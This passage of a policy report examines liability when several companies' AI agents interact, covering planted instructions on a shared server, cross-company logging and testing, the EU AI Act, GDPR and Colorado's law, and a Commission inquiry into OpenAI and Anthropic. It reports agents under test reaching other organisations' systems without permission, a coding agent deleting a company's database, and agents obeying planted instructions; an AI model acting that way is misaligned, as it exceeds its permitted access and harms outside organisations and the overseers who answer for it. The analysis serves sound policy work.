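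In one of their examples, a contractor asks a company's chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request in plain text to the company's booking agent, which assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form with fields for the departure airport and cabin class, the booking agent would see that they were empty and ask. The company owns both agents, so it can add the form itself.

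Now suppose the booking agent belongs to a travel agency. The company can make its chatbot send complete details, but only the agency can make its agent stop and ask when a field is empty. On an open network, the chatbot might deal with an agency it has never used. The two companies would then have to rely on a common format that a standards body wrote and both adopted.

In a second example, an attacker uses the hypothetical market-data server to plant instructions in many companies' agents. Even the server's operator, the best-placed party, can't undo all of the damage.

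| Failure | What the deploying company can do | What another party can do | What no single party can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incomplete booking request | Send full details and check the ticket before paying | The travel agency can require every field | Make all travel agencies use the same form |
| Instructions planted on a shared server | Limit what its agent can do after reading outside text | The operator can remove the instructions, and publishers can sign their tools | Find and delete every copy that agents have passed on |

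The first failure is probably more common. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which agents failing to coordinate accounted for about a third of failures in multi-agent systems. But the second failure could affect dozens of companies at once, and a company using the server could not prevent it, no matter how careful it was.

### Tracing an outcome through several companies' records

When several agents contribute to an outcome, investigators have to piece together what happened from separate records. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent's log include both the message and how the agent interpreted it. In the earlier coffee order, the buyer's log would then show "18 bags" and the supplier's "18 crates", which would explain the dispute.

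Some harmful outcomes cannot be traced to a faulty step. Each agent may act reasonably on what it receives, and the harm may come only from how the agents interact, as in tacit price coordination.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that an agent's actions can be hard to reconstruct even within one organisation. Agents produce long, repetitive logs, and some tools run outside the systems the organisation monitors. The same prompt can also lead to different actions, so investigators can't establish what happened just by running the agent again.

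Investigators also need companies to cooperate when an incident involves more than one of them. If an order passes through four companies, and each has an independent 90% chance of having kept the relevant records and being willing to share them, the chance of getting all four sets is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Investigators then still have to match the entries, which is difficult if each company uses its own order numbers. Companies could solve much of this by agreeing in their contracts on a shared reference number, a minimum period for keeping logs and a duty to hand them over after an incident. A contractual duty is more reliable than voluntary sharing because the company at fault has the most reason to withhold its records.

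Reid and colleagues also want every agent to have an identifiable party that is accountable for it. An injured customer would then know whom to contact, but not which of several companies made the mistake.

### Testing agents that belong to different owners

Agents that pass their tests separately can still fail together, so a company needs to test them in combination. It can do this with its own agents, but a supplier may not want to lend its agent for testing. This is because the agent's instructions may include the supplier's lowest acceptable price, and a realistic test might place real orders.

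The number of combinations also grows quickly. A marketplace with 50 companies has 1,225 possible pairs of agents and 19,600 groups of three. Results go out of date too. If a buyer has 20 suppliers and each changes its agent once a month, the buyer faces 240 changes a year, or almost one every working day.

A marketplace operator could make this manageable by requiring each new agent to trade first with a standard set of test agents, including some that send incomplete orders or planted instructions. These tests would catch many misunderstandings, but not problems that appear only between two particular companies' agents. The Five Eyes agencies recommend testing agents both with and without other agents present, and concede that current methods only partly reflect real use. They also recommend safety engineering techniques that examine a whole system instead of its parts. These techniques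 require information from every owner, so a supplier that withholds details of its agent can obstruct them too.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. It has no separate category for agents. Its two main roles are the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system. Cooley notes that the Act also covers importers and distributors. Companies outside the EU must comply if people in the EU use the output, as Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains.

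The Act bans some uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

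An agent's risk category in the EU depends on what it is for, not on how independently it acts. An agent like Luna, which recommended dismissing a shop employee, would probably be high-risk. An agent that negotiated a million-euro supply contract would usually not be, and neither would a coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed many of the duties that were due to start on 2 August. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, according to the National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery and lifts, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European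 Union*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments ban some further uses of AI and expand the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models.

One duty that did start in August 2026 requires that people interacting with an AI system can tell it is AI. It would apply to an agent that chats with a supplier's sales representative, but not to one that only sends requests to the supplier's server. It therefore would not settle Amazon's complaint that Perplexity's browser did not identify itself.

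### Data protection law on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and does not depend on the AI Act's dates. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law permits or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human review and contest the result.

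The word "alone" could have let companies avoid the rule by splitting a decision between them. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of that gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated credit scores but left lending decisions to the banks. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on that score. By the same reasoning, a company whose agent only makes recommendations may be making the decisions if its customer nearly always follows them.

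The GDPR also helps people who cannot tell which company was at fault. If several companies share responsibility for harm from the same use of personal data, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then recover the others' shares. But the law protects only individuals, so it would not help a business whose agent had agreed to a bad price. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a separate bill.

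### Colorado's "consequential decisions"

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad AI law, but it repealed the law before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated decisions that treat protected groups worse.

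The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines consequential decisions as those about a person's access to, or terms for, education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. An order for $10,000 of coffee does not count, however much it matters to the buyer. The law applies if software "materially influences" the decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. A program that only summarises applications for a person to read is exempt, though a misleading summary can change the result.

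Developers must tell deployers what their software is for, what its limits are and how people should review its output, and must report important updates. Deployers must tell people that they use such software. After an unfavourable decision, they have 30 days to explain the software's role and how to request more information. The person affected can correct false data and ask for human review, but the deployer must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

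The law's definition of a real review is stricter than most. The reviewer needs training, authority to change the decision and enough information about the software. They must also consider the available primary evidence and must not accept the software's answer by default. Cigna's doctors, who reportedly signed refusals without opening patients' files, would not have met this standard. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it.

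The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by 1 January, and published an interim draft in October. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules, while business groups wanted more time. California's privacy rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January, though Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that many systems may fall outside them because the underlying law covers only certain businesses.

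### Where a chain of companies does not fit

Suppose an employer uses a recruiting agent from a software company. The agent runs on another company's model and asks a background-check firm's agent about each applicant. The background-check agent searches a public website for court records, finds someone else with the same name as an applicant and reports that person's conviction. The recruiting agent then rejects the applicant.

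| Party | Likely role under the EU AI Act | Likely role under Colorado's law |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Recruiting software company | Provider | Developer |
| Model vendor | Provider of a general-purpose model, with separate duties | None, unless it intends or markets the model for such decisions |
| Background-check firm | Provider if its agent evaluates applicants, otherwise unclear | Developer if it markets the agent for hiring |
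| Court records website | Probably none | Probably none, since databases are exempt |

The rules are clear for the two ends of the chain, but the mistake happened in the middle. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the companies that supply its components. This works if the provider chose the background-check firm in advance, but an agent that found the firm itself could use its service without either company having signed anything.

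A deployer can also become a provider under the Act without realising it, by giving a general-purpose system a high-risk task. A manager who asks an ordinary office agent to rank 40 job applicants could therefore make her employer responsible for the technical documentation of a system that another company built.

Colorado's law has a similar problem with components. A company is not a developer if someone builds its component into a decision system without its actual knowledge. This protects the maker of a general search tool from duties it could not have foreseen, but it also leaves the maker with no duty to provide information about the tool. The employer only has to tell the rejected applicant what the developer passed on about the software and its data sources. She might learn the recruiting agent's name and version but not that the false match came from another firm's search, and that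 firm could repeat the mistake for her next application.

The GDPR handles this case better. If the employer relied heavily on the background check, the SCHUFA ruling could make the firm that ran it responsible for an automated decision of its own. The person checked would still have to find out that the firm was involved.

### The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

In summer 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached other organisations' systems without permission. The incidents raised a question about the rules for developers of general-purpose models, a different part of the AI Act. Nemko Digital explains that providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began in August 2025, but Tech Policy Press notes that the Commission could not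 investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026.

The first requests for information went to the developers of the most advanced models and covered security, testing by outsiders and how the companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

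By 6 December, the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission might do so in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected any organisations based in the EU. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

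Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. If the models were unreleased, the exemption seems to apply, since a developer must be able to test a dangerous model before deciding whether to sell it.

There are two main arguments against applying the exemption. The first is that it does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the affected organisations' systems were real. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not fit an agent leaving a test by accident well. The second argument, which looks stronger, is that the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The reference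 to development would have little effect if everything before a model's release were exempt. People familiar with the inquiry made a similar point to Bloomberg, saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The outcome may depend on facts that are not public, such as which models took part and whether earlier versions were already on sale. The exemption covers only the AI Act, so other laws, including those on hacking and data protection, still apply to the tests. Even if the Commission wins, the fine will not compensate the organisations whose systems the agents entered, so those organisations would have to bring their own claims.

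### Do new rules duplicate existing duties?

Companies must already take reasonable care, keep their contracts and protect the data they hold. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay for its chatbot's mistake without relying on any AI-specific law. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks instead of creating a separate discipline. Many of their recommendations, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs, are long-standing rules for employees and software.

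Extra rules also cost money, and different rules for the same decision can conflict. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues that Colorado's draft rules go beyond the law they implement and differ needlessly from other state and federal rules, and that the state has not estimated their cost. The Chamber wants the first duties to take effect at least a year after the rules are final. The state has instead promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", which the Chamber considers too vague to plan around. The complaint about duplication is weaker for lenders, because a notice they send under federal credit rules already counts under the Colorado law if it contains the same information.

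The main reply is that existing duties apply to one company at a time, and no company can see the whole chain. The buyer and the supplier in the coffee example could each show a court that they had been careful. In the hiring example, the rejected applicant would have to prove which company was careless, using records she does not have. Reid and colleagues identify such risks, which no existing party can control, as a gap for policymakers to consider.

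This reply is a good argument for requiring companies to link their records, identify their agents to one another and share information after an incident, but a poor one for adding another general duty to manage risk, since careful companies already do that. Most of the duties in the EU and Colorado laws concern a single system and its documentation, so they only partly fill the gap.

The EU came closer to filling that gap with a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems to people claiming damages. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's revised product liability law makes it easier to obtain evidence about defective software, but only individuals can claim under it. A company in PocketOS's position would still depend on its contracts and on the other companies' willingness to share their logs.
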